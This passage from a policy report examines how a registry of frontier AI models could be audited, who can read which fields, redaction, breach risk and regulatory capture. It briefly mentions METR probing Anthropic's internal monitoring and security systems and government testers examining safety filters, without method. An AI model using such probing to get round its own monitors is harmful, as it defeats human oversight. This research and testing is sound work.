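Auditors also need specific commitments to check. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that leading companies' safety frameworks sometimes lacked numerical thresholds. If M's developer promises to delay release when cyberattack risk is "too high", an auditor can confirm that managers discussed the risk but can't tell whether the developer broke its promise. If it promises to delay release when M completes more than 20 percent of a set of test attacks, the auditor can run the tests to see whether M exceeds that threshold.

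The tests may be out of date. Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that AI systems are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them. Annual audits, such as those Illinois will require from 2028, add further delay. M's developer will release a larger version nine months after M, so an auditor might finish examining M after most customers have stopped using it. Auditors should therefore check a sample of entries soon after filing and leave the broader review of the company for the annual audit.

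### Whistleblowers

An employee may be the only person who can tell officials that a company has an unregistered internal model or keeps test results that differ from those it filed. The AI Office has opened separate channels for whistleblowers, for complaints, and for companies that build products on a developer's model.

Employees take a considerable risk by speaking out. Winshell (2025) found in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments to the state's law narrowed the group of people it protects. Koch (2026) argues in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* that recent firings at OpenAI show the danger of relying on companies to supervise themselves. Koch helps AI whistleblowers and so is not a neutral observer, but firings would plausibly discourage other employees whatever the reasons for them.

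If only officials can read the registry, an engineer who knows M's true training compute can't tell that the registered figure is false. The registry could let employees submit a figure in confidence and have its staff compare it with the registered one. Staff should not tell the employee whether the figures match, because a rival could otherwise pose as an employee and submit guesses until one was right.

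## Who should be able to read which records?

Publishing M's registered training compute would let an engineer catch a false figure, but it would also let rivals estimate what M cost. A registry therefore has to decide field by field who can read a record, based on what disclosure would harm.

### What disclosure could harm

Training compute, architecture and training data are mainly commercial secrets, because competitors could learn from them which methods worked and how much those methods cost. These secrets lose value as rivals catch up. McKernon and colleagues worry that publishing them could also hurt the public, since developers who can see one another's progress might race and neglect safety.

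The location of M's weights, the measures that protect them and the names of the staff who can access them are security-sensitive because a thief could use them. The public gains almost nothing from knowing these details, and they stay dangerous for as long as M is worth stealing.

Detailed results of dangerous-capability tests could harm people outside the company, because an attacker could reuse the prompts that made M help.

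Developers shouldn't decide alone which of these harms applies. Hattingh (2025), in *New AI Transparency Rules Have a Trade Secrets Problem*, notes that American law can treat almost any information as a trade secret if a firm keeps it secret and gains commercially from doing so. Even the fact that a developer is pursuing a particular capability may qualify. A company could therefore claim, sometimes correctly, that its safety-testing method is a trade secret.

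### The case for secrecy

McKernon and colleagues would let only approved officials read the records. They argue that a private registry would be quicker to set up because it would face less public scrutiny, avoid legal disputes over which information existing laws protect, and meet less resistance from developers.

Secrecy may also make developers more candid. Charnock and colleagues note that a company that must publish what it learns about its own practices has a reason not to look too closely. Confidential reviews have found problems. A staff member of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new weaknesses. Anthropic and OpenAI also let British and American government testers examine unreleased versions of their safety filters, then used the results to strengthen them. It would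 have been unwise for either company to publish those weaknesses before fixing them.

But the companies invited these reviewers in, whereas a developer that files only because the law requires it may be no more open with officials than with the public. Avoiding public scrutiny is also a doubtful advantage for a registry meant to hold companies accountable.

### The case for publicity

Outsiders can check only what they can read. *Silent Revision* (2026) collected every public version of twelve developers' safety frameworks, along with each company's account of its changes. It concluded that readers can rarely follow the revisions properly and that the gaps are not random. Outside researchers could not have done this study if only officials had held the frameworks.

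Public access to filings matters most where officials have few ways to check them. Journalists can't report that a company broke a promise if the promise is secret, and Americans for Responsible Innovation expects enforcement of California's law to depend on media reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions.

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which experts wrote for the state's governor, argues that public information is much more likely to lead to accountability because journalists, campaigners and researchers can use it, not just governments. It adds that developers can publish general details of risks without undermining security, especially if other models have already shown the same risks. That argument supports disclosing that a model can find software flaws, but not publishing the prompts that make it do so.

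Public records also let people check on officials. If M's entry showed a score above its developer's own limit and New York did nothing, a legislator could ask why. If the records were secret, only the officials and the developer would know that the score had exceeded the limit.

Publication doesn't guarantee understanding, as the twelve frameworks show. A registry could help by requiring developers to list what they changed in each version.

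### Redaction in the states and in Europe

American state laws start with a public document and let the developer remove parts of it. California and Illinois have redaction rules similar to New York's.

Officials may never see the parts of a safety plan that a developer redacts. New York's original bill would have let the attorney general read the full plan, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. The redaction section of the New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, as amended, gives no official a right to read the unredacted plan.

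In Illinois, auditors will see the unredacted documents, but the state's emergency agency and attorney general will receive only a redacted copy of the audit report (Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*). No state body has an explicit right to the full report (DLA Piper, 2026). A private firm that M's developer hires and pays would therefore know more about M than the state does. The attorney general could probably demand the full report during a lawsuit, but would first need grounds to sue.

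Developers that sign the European Commission's voluntary *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) must give the AI Office a report on each model's risks and safeguards by the time the model goes on sale. They may redact only what national security laws require. They must publish a summary only if it is needed to assess or reduce serious risks, and they can skip it if the model is at least as safe as a comparable earlier one. M's October version might therefore have no public summary.

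A registry could combine the two approaches, with a full copy for officials and a public copy whose redactions officials can challenge. Hattingh proposes such a procedure for the American laws:

1. The developer sends its redactions and its reasons to the attorney general.
2. The attorney general decides whether each redaction meets the legal standard.
3. If not, the developer can defend it or suggest another way to inform the public.
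4. The developer publishes the corrected version.

Hattingh would also bar developers from withholding a trade secret that the public needs to understand a catastrophic risk, though they could still withhold it on safety grounds. This limit on trade secret claims is the more important change, because without it even a diligent attorney general would have to accept a valid claim that hid a serious danger.

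### Opening the records later

McKernon and colleagues suggest secrecy only as a starting point, but American law could make it hard to open the records later. The Constitution's Takings Clause requires the government to pay for private property it takes, and courts treat trade secrets as property.

Hattingh describes how the Supreme Court applied this rule in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto*, a case about publishing pesticide data. The company's rights depended on what it could reasonably expect when it submitted the data. Data it submitted under a promise of secrecy was protected, but data it submitted after the promise ended was not. In 2002 an appeals court went further and protected tobacco companies' ingredient lists, although nobody had explicitly promised to keep them secret.

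A registry that wants to publish M's exact compute in 2028 should therefore say so before the developer files in 2027. Hattingh suggests that a law could also present disclosure as a condition of a benefit, such as registration. That would be harder to defend if selling an unregistered model were illegal, because the developer would have little choice about registering.

### Who would see what

The European Commission has already worked out a scheme for different readers. The European Commission's *Model Documentation Form*, which accompanies the code, marks each item for the AI Office, for national authorities or for firms that build products on the model. It asks for some figures twice, at different levels of detail:

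| | AI Office | National authorities | Firms building on the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | At least two significant figures | Order of magnitude | Nothing |
| Number of parameters | At least two significant figures | A range | The same range |
| Amount of training data | At least two significant figures | At least one significant figure | Nothing |

The form protects M's compute less well than it appears to. M has a trillion parameters, at the top of the range from 500 billion to a trillion, and its developer trained it on 50 trillion tokens. A national authority would know that range and the token count. The Commission's formula multiplies parameters by tokens by six, so the authority could calculate that training M took between about 1.5 × 10^26 and 3 × 10^26 operations. Before opening a registry, its staff should give someone only the fields that one group can read and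 ask them to work out the rest.

The scheme below is for a registry with more kinds of readers. "Home" means the registry that holds a model's main record, and "abroad" means the other members of its federation.

| Field | Public | Firms building on the model | Vetted researchers | Officials at home | Officials abroad |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name, developer, version, status, file hash | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
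| Training compute | One significant figure; exact after a year | Exact, if they modify the model | Exact | Exact | Exact |
| Size and architecture | Size range and general type | Same as public | Same as public | Exact size; details on request | Exact size |
| Training data | Summary of types and sources | Same as public | Amounts and selection methods | Amounts and selection methods | Summary; more on request |
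| Dangerous-capability tests | Test names, overall scores, developer's limits | Also the precautions to take | Full results, in a secure room | Full results | Overall scores; full results in a secure room |
| Protection of weights | Date and result of last inspection | Same as public | Same as public | Everything, by inspection, without a copy | Same as public |
| Models used only internally | Total for all developers | Same as public | Same as public | Full entry | Neutral code |
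| Safety incidents | Summary once the flaw is fixed | Immediate warning if they need to act | Full report once the flaw is fixed | Full report | Full report if their country is at risk |

### The contested entries

**Training compute.** A rival would learn little from a value rounded to one significant figure, such as "3 × 10^26", because Epoch AI can already estimate compute from test scores to within a factor of about two. Developers might still object to publishing it. The company that fine-tuned M for banking would learn that its fine-tuning used far less compute than the EU's limit for becoming responsible for a new model, and an engineer who knew the true figure could tell if the published one was a large lie.

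Everyone should be able to read a model's file hash, because firms that download the weights have the most use for it and the hash reveals nothing about how the model works. The Commission's form designates evidence of a model's authenticity, such as a file hash, for officials but not for firms that build on the model.

European customers already receive the model's size range and a short description of its architecture, so publishing this information would do the developer almost no harm.

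**Training data.** Copyright owners want a full list of sources, but developers fear that rivals would copy it. The registry could instead let website owners who prove control of their site ask whether M's developer had used it and get a yes or no.

**Test results.** A high cyberattack score might attract criminals to M, but developers already publish such results. Anthropic announced a large jump in hacking ability for its Mythos model before releasing it. In its safety framework, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), OpenAI promises to publish the scope and results of tests on major models, though it may redact them to protect intellectual property or safety. The main change would be that officials could challenge the redactions.

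Hospitals and other customers may need to know about a model's weaknesses, but a secret shared with thousands of them would soon leak. The developer should tell them what precautions to take, such as not letting the model open email attachments without supervision, but not how an attack works.

Researchers need the full results to repeat the tests, which officials may lack the skills to do themselves. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) suggests sharing sensitive material with vetted people under agreed terms. Where even that is too risky, it suggests that authors register what they are withholding and why, then release it when the danger falls. A registry should publish a similar list for every entry, so that readers can distinguish a withheld test from one the developer never ran.

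The EU code defines an independent outsider as someone with no financial, operational or management dependence on the developer. An employee of a rival could meet that definition, so a model registry's vetting should also exclude people who work for other developers.

**Protection of the weights.** Even domestic officials could read M's security plan only at the developer's offices and would not keep a copy. The public would see only the date of the last official inspection and whether the developer passed. A pass could create false confidence. Publishing a failure would alert thieves to a weakness, so the registry should not report one until the developer has fixed the problem.

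**Models used only internally.** Charnock and colleagues warn that news of a rival's shift towards internal use could push other developers to speed up. Publishing a total for the whole industry avoids naming any developer. When the developer releases M in July, the public entry should add that staff had used it since May, so outsiders can see how long companies use their best models internally before releasing them.

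California's constitution requires its legislature to justify any exemption from the public records law. The legislature justified the exemption for incident reports by saying that the information "could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident", and did not mention trade secrets. The legislature's reason becomes much weaker once the developer has fixed the flaw and the emergency is over.

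From January 2027, California must also produce a yearly report of anonymized information about incidents. Anonymity may not work with only a few dozen developers. If M's cyberattack were the year's only incident, the report would either point to M's developer or be too vague to use. A named summary would be more useful to the hospitals that rely on M.

### Officials abroad and the cost of extra copies

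Foreign officials need to know about a dangerous model on sale in their country, but a developer's home government may see their access as a way to spy. New York and California already have different rules on sharing. New York's office may send other governmental entities both incident reports and the summaries of risks from internal use, so Narayan's plan needs no separate legal basis for the summaries. California's law lets officials send incident reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and "appropriate state agencies", which probably means California's own. It does not list other states or foreign governments, and this power does not cover the summaries. New York could therefore tell California about M more easily than California could tell New York.

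Sharing a record by copying it also creates another place to steal it from. Suppose a single registry has a 2 percent chance of a breach each year, and an intruder who gets in takes everything. If five members each keep a full copy, the chance that an intruder breaches at least one of them in a year is:

**1 − 0.98^5 ≈ 9.6 percent**

Over ten years, the chance of a complete leak is about 18 percent with one store and 64 percent with five copies.

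If each member instead holds a different fifth of the records, breaches are just as frequent, but a typical breach exposes only a fifth of the records. The average loss is 5 × 2 percent × 1/5, or 2 percent of the records a year, the same as with one store. An intruder would have to breach all five members to get every record.

| | Chance of any breach in a year | Average share of records exposed in a year | Chance that everything leaks in a year |
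|---|---|---|---|
| One store | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| Five full copies | 9.6% | 9.6% | 9.6% |
| Five stores with a fifth each | 9.6% | 2% | About 1 in 300 million |

The 2 percent is only an illustration, and the calculation makes two unsafe assumptions: that the stores are equally secure and that breaches are independent. The intruder who broke into the American chemical security system got in through a commercial remote access device. Five registries could easily buy the same product, and a single flaw in it could then expose all of them.

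Suppose half of each store's risk comes from software the stores share. Each year there is a 1 percent chance that someone exploits a flaw in all five at once, and each store has a further 1 percent chance of a separate breach. With full copies, the yearly chance of a complete leak falls to 5.9 percent, because some breaches now happen together. With the records split, that chance rises from 1 in 300 million to about 1 in 100. Splitting the records therefore protects against a complete leak only if the members use different systems.

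Unequal security also changes the result. If one office is new and understaffed, with a 10 percent chance of a breach each year, and the other four stay at 2 percent, the chance of a complete leak rises to 17 percent a year when all five hold full copies. When the records are split equally among the offices, the average loss rises to 3.6 percent of the records a year, nearly twice that of a single store. One well-funded registry could be safer than either arrangement.

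These figures are a reason to copy only the basic facts about M and to let foreign officials read the full test results in a secure room at the home registry. Traveling there or using a supervised connection would be slow, so the home registry should send them a short warning at once if M endangers people in their country.

In these figures, every record is also equally harmful, but a leak of M's security plan could do more damage than a leak of the rest of its file. If officials couldn't wait for the developer to provide the plan after a theft, the registry could hold an encrypted copy and a court could hold the key. If the registry and the court used different systems, each with a 2 percent chance of a breach per year, thieves would get both the copy and the key in the same year about once in 2,500 years. A thief could also steal the encrypted copy and wait years for the key, so each year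 the registry should encrypt the plan with a new key and the court should destroy the old key.

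## Who could capture the registry?

Encryption and access rules protect a registry from outsiders. They do much less against someone with lawful control of the office, who could approve the readers, choose which filings to check and decide which developers have to file at all. Four parties might try to gain that control:

- The registrants might want a higher compute threshold, fewer questions and lenient inspectors.
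- The government of the day might use the records against a company it dislikes, or close the registry to please one it likes.
- A contractor that runs the software might put its own income first.
- A foreign state with a seat in an international registry might shield its own developers or read their rivals' files.

### Registrants

In early 2024, Wei, Ezell and colleagues studied how companies were trying to influence American AI rules (*How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*). Their 17 interviews, one of them with a group, were mostly with congressional staff, academics and people at think tanks. They did not contact anyone then working for a company that develops general-purpose models. Each interviewee saw a list of possible channels of influence and named the most important ones. The last column below shows how the most common answers would apply to a registry.

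| Channel | Interviews | What it could mean for a registry |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | 15 | Officials adopt the companies' view of which risks are worth recording |
| Advocacy, such as lobbying and private meetings | 13 | Lawmakers raise the threshold or cut the penalties |
| Influence over academics | 10 | Researchers who depend on a developer design the tests it reports |
| Managing information | 9 | Developers hold back facts that would justify a new field |
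| Status | 7 | Officials defer to famous engineers and executives |
| Influence over the media | 7 | Journalists repeat a company's account of its own entry |

Most interviewees did not think that companies had captured American policy. They mainly feared weak rules or none, and only three discussed companies using regulation to affect competition. The interviews took place before any American state had a frontier AI law, and a list shown to interviewees may have prompted some of their answers. No one suggested that companies were trying to shape the structure of the regulators, but little regulatory structure existed at the time.

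New York's RAISE Act is a more recent test. The legislature passed it in June 2025 despite lobbying by industry groups such as NetChoice. The groups then pressed the governor to reject it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Tech Groups Ramp Up Lobbying With NY Gov. Hochul on AI Measure* (2025). San Francisco Public Press reports that lobbyists exploited the governor's power to wait until the end of the year to sign a bill and to negotiate changes to it without disclosing the details.

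Hochul's draft replaced the original text with wording almost identical to California's, Axios reported in *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill* (2025). Legislators strengthened the draft before she signed the bill, according to City & State (2025).

| Provision | Legislature's bill | Final law |
|---|---|---|
| Largest penalties | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
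| Deadline for incident reports | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Start date | March 2026 | January 2027 |

New York Law Journal (2025) says that opponents of New York's RAISE Act failed to extend the reporting deadline to as many as 15 days but got reports limited to more serious events. The final law also covers fewer developers, according to AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments*.

These changes favour the developers, but that alone doesn't prove capture. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026), drawing on the political scientist Daniel Carpenter, notes that a rule can match an industry's wishes for other reasons. The American Prospect reported that technology interests that favoured the new wording had recently held fundraisers for the governor. But Transformer's *New York’s governor is trying to turn the RAISE Act into an SB 53 copycat* cites sources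 who said the draft went further than the state's own technology lobby had asked. The lobby had preferred some of the legislature's wording. People with no stake in a developer can also support lighter rules, and the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) calls mandatory transparency the right starting point for a fast-changing technology. The episode strongly suggests that industry influenced the law but is weaker evidence that it captured the state.

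Developers are spending more on lobbying at the federal level too. POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026) found that OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million on federal lobbying in the third quarter of 2026, 61 percent more than a year earlier. Gold's *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (2026) reports that Meta alone spent $5.9 million that quarter. These totals cover everything the companies lobby about, and some of the companies favour more oversight.

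The AI industry also spends money on elections. *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026) describes super PACs (groups that can spend unlimited amounts on campaigns) backed by OpenAI and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. They aim to block state AI rules and punish lawmakers who promote them. According to IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*, one of these groups, Leading the Future, said it would target Alex Bores, a sponsor of the RAISE Act, in his campaign for Congress. Even if such an effort fails, other legislators may hesitate to propose a stricter registry.

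Formal public comments seem to matter less. Tran and colleagues examined 2,664 comments on 40 federal requests for views about AI. For comments of the same length, businesses cited less evidence than other groups, while universities, governments and civil society groups cited more research and legal sources. They found little support for the idea that companies capture policy through comments alone. But citation counts can't show whose comments officials believed, and private meetings leave no comparable record.

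Birhane, Angius and colleagues, in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, searched 100 news articles for a wider range of tactics and found 249 instances. The most common were attempts to shape public debate, and breaches or disputed readings of existing law. The study does not measure how far companies have succeeded. News articles also cover some tactics better than others, since reporters would rarely hear about a private conversation over M's entry.

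### Staff and the threshold

Once a registry opens, developers can try to influence the office that runs it as well as the legislature. The basic problem, described in *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), is that officials who know they lack expertise ask the people who have it, and those people work for the dominant companies. New York's office has only just begun hiring, so it will probably need outside help to judge its first filings.

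Staff can also move between regulators and AI companies. One of Wei and colleagues' interviewees expected companies to compete to hire the people who wrote the first AI rules, because of their contacts. An inspector who hopes to work for M's developer has a reason not to annoy it. Companies can also pay for technical posts inside government, which fills real staffing gaps but leaves officials relying on a registrant's money.

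Changing the threshold may be the quietest way to capture a registry. Wei and colleagues report that companies tried to raise the compute threshold in the EU's AI Act. If American lawmakers raised theirs from 10^26 to 10^27 operations, M and Grok-3 would both fall below it. Neither developer would have to ask for an exemption or break a rule, and the public would see only a shorter list.

New York's legislators are already debating again which developers to cover. StateScoop's *New York’s RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight* (2026) describes a bill, introduced in late October, that would cover developers that have spent more than $1 billion on frontier models over three years. This would include well-funded companies with no product and little revenue. However, a company could avoid a spending test by moving costs to an affiliate, unless the law counted both companies' spending together.

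### The government of the day

A government can capture a registry by enforcing its rules selectively. It could demand M's full test results, question every figure and suspend M's entry over a small error, while accepting a worse filing from a company it favoured. The June 2026 restrictions on Anthropic's models show that an administration may act against a particular developer even without a registry. A government can also be selectively lenient. Birhane and colleagues cite the Trump administration's decision to halt oversight of Meta's alleged misuse of people's financial data. Leniency is harder to spot because the company that benefits has no reason to complain.

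Giving the office powers beyond keeping a list would make it much more valuable to capture. The RAISE Act 2.0 would let New York's AI office limit the computing that developers use for training and automated research when necessary to reduce catastrophic risk. Its supporters want the state to be able to slow a dangerous race. But a governor could then threaten M's developer with the loss of its next training run, and a rival could gain months by persuading the office to impose a limit.

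*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that industry is only one of many groups that would try to sway a central AI regulator. Schools, hospitals, banks, lawyers and media companies all earn income that AI might threaten. The paper therefore prefers private governance. Its warning applies mainly to a body that can block a model's sale, because a bank would gain little from controlling a registry that only lists names and compute figures.

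The government can also withdraw the registry's legal basis, as President Trump did when he revoked the federal reporting order in 2025. State registries are harder to end. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) reports that the Electronic Privacy Information Center has contested every federal attempt to override state AI laws since December 2025.

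Congress is a more serious threat to state registers. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a June House proposal to block state AI laws for three years. If Congress passed a version that covered registration, M could be sold, replaced and withdrawn before New York could ask about it.

### Contractors

McKernon and colleagues accept that outside firms can often run a registry faster and more cheaply than a government, because they already have the expertise. They still oppose giving them much of the work, and cite two cases:

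- American regulators relied on firms such as Moody's and S&P to judge how risky bonds were. This reliance contributed to the mortgage crisis of 2008.
- The Federal Aviation Administration lets companies certify parts of their own work on aircraft. After a series of failures and crashes at Boeing, investigators blamed shortcomings in how the company had certified its planes.

Both arrangements created a conflict of interest, because bond issuers paid the agencies that rated them and Boeing checked its own work. McKernon and colleagues also want the people who monitor AI to work closely with those who write policy.

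Their examples are persuasive for work that involves judgement, such as deciding whether M's safety tests were adequate, but less so for storing records. The company that keeps the worldwide register of aircraft claims doesn't decide whether a claim is true, so lenders have little reason to seek its favour.

Starting in 2028, Illinois will have each large developer hire its own auditor, which is close to the credit-rating model. The RAISE Act 2.0 would instead use examiners licensed by New York. The state could remove a bad examiner by revoking its licence, but developers might still pick the most lenient examiner if they were allowed to choose. The state could prevent this by assigning examiners itself and paying them from a fund that all developers contribute to.

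A contractor that only runs the software could still delay adding a new field, charge the government to export its own data or stop work during a dispute. The contractor could also be sold, as the attempted sale of .org showed. Several large AI companies also rent out computers, so a registry might store M's file on a rival's servers. If the office encrypted the records and kept the keys, the rival couldn't read them, but it could still switch off the service. The contract should therefore give the government ownership of the data, a copy of the software and the right to move both at short notice.

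### Foreign states

In an international registry, a company could persuade its own government to vote in its interest. Two interviewees told Wei and colleagues about Cédric O, a former French digital minister who co-founded the AI company Mistral and then lobbied for an exemption in the EU's AI Act that would help the company. Others said that lobbyists in Europe appealed to national interests to get better terms for local developers.

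A member state could appoint friendly staff, withhold its contribution or block a change of threshold. If the registry had nine members and any change needed six votes, four countries could keep an outdated threshold in place indefinitely. The rule would stop a hostile majority from suddenly raising the threshold, but it would also favour whoever benefited from the existing one.

A state could also use its seat to read other countries' files. Under the treaty that Scher and colleagues propose, for example, the United States and China would learn about each other's training runs. This risk is smaller if the international body holds only basic facts and if no official handles files on companies from their own country.

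### How the designs compare

| Design | What control of it offers | Who might notice | What nobody outside may notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single registry | Every record and all the rules | Legislators, courts and journalists, who have one office to watch | Changes to secret entries |
| Federation | One member's records and rules | Other members that list the same models | Changes to entries that only one member holds |
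| Public ledger | The power to admit or refuse entries | Anyone with an old copy, if the operator rewrites the past | Filings that the operator refused |

A single registry has one budget, one director and one set of decisions, so a small group of outsiders can follow it closely. It also offers the largest reward, because a company that wins a weaker rule there wins it for the whole country.

A federation gives honest members a way to expose a captured one. In the earlier example, New York listed 9 models and shared 6 of them with California, 5 with the EU and 4 with both. The number that only New York lists is:

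**9 − 6 − 5 + 4 = 2**

If someone gained control of New York's registry and deleted all its entries, the other members would still have records of 7 of the 9 models and would know that something was wrong.

Developers would also look for the federation's weakest member, and would need to capture only that one if the others accepted its findings. Common rules carry a related risk. Hochul's draft shows how easily one state can copy another's law, so a concession that companies win in one state may reach the next without their having to argue for it again. A federation's common rules should set a minimum that members can exceed, as New York did when it kept its 72-hour deadline while adopting much of California's wording.

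A public ledger makes it hard for a captured operator to change past entries, but it doesn't constrain whoever sets the admission rules. The operator could refuse a new developer's filing, and the ledger would still look complete. It could also accept a filing it knew to be false. Each developer should therefore get a signed receipt on the day it files, and the operator should log every refusal with a reason. Changes to the threshold and the admission rules should also go on the ledger, so that nobody could change them unnoticed.

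### Testing the safeguards

A statute protects a registry better than an executive order does, but it doesn't protect it from the legislature that passed it or, for a state registry, from Congress. The law should therefore also specify where the records go if the filing duty ends, perhaps to a court or a state archive.

Writing the threshold into the statute stops officials from moving it to help a favored developer. But as more models cross a fixed threshold, developers gain a reasonable argument for raising it. One compromise would let the office lower the threshold on its own but require a legislative vote to raise it. Before that vote, the office would publish the number of models that would leave the registry. If the proposal were to raise it to 10^27, legislators would know that they were removing M.

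Independent copies of the registry protect against deletion and quiet editing, but not against a false filing that a lenient office accepted. They work best when the holder answers to different political leaders, because a copy in another department of the same government may not survive an order from that government's leader.

Publishing enforcement decisions would make favouritism easier to detect. Suppose six developers file late, and the office fines only the two that have criticised the governor. A random choice of two would pick that pair 1 time in 15. The pattern would be suspicious but not conclusive, so the office should also publish its reasons for each fine and each decision not to impose one. It should disclose its meetings with registrants and where its senior staff worked before joining and after leaving. Waiting periods before officials can join a developer would also help,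 though they make it harder to recruit the few people with the right skills.

Dividing power within a government is another partial check. New York's AI office keeps the register, while the attorney general, whom voters elect separately from the governor, can sue developers. A governor who wanted to protect a company would need the attorney general to cooperate. Either could still treat a company unfairly without the other's help, so companies still need the right of appeal.

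Mixed funding would protect a registry from losing all its money at once. New York will charge its costs to the developers. Suppose such an office costs $10 million a year and divides the bill by revenue, so that the largest developer pays 30 percent:

| Source of money | Lost if the largest developer refuses to pay | Lost if the legislature cuts its share |
|---|---|---|
| Developers only | 30% | Nothing |
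| Half developers, half state budget | 15% | 50% |
| State budget only | Nothing | 100% |

If the office got half its money from the state and half from developers, and held a year's budget in reserve, it could keep working for two years without the state's share, or more than six without the largest developer's. The table makes the system in which only developers pay look more secure than it is, because a legislature that wanted to weaken the office could also abolish the charge. A fixed formula for each developer's share matters more than the exact split between the state and developers. If officials negotiated the shares every year, M's developer could ask for something in return for paying on time.
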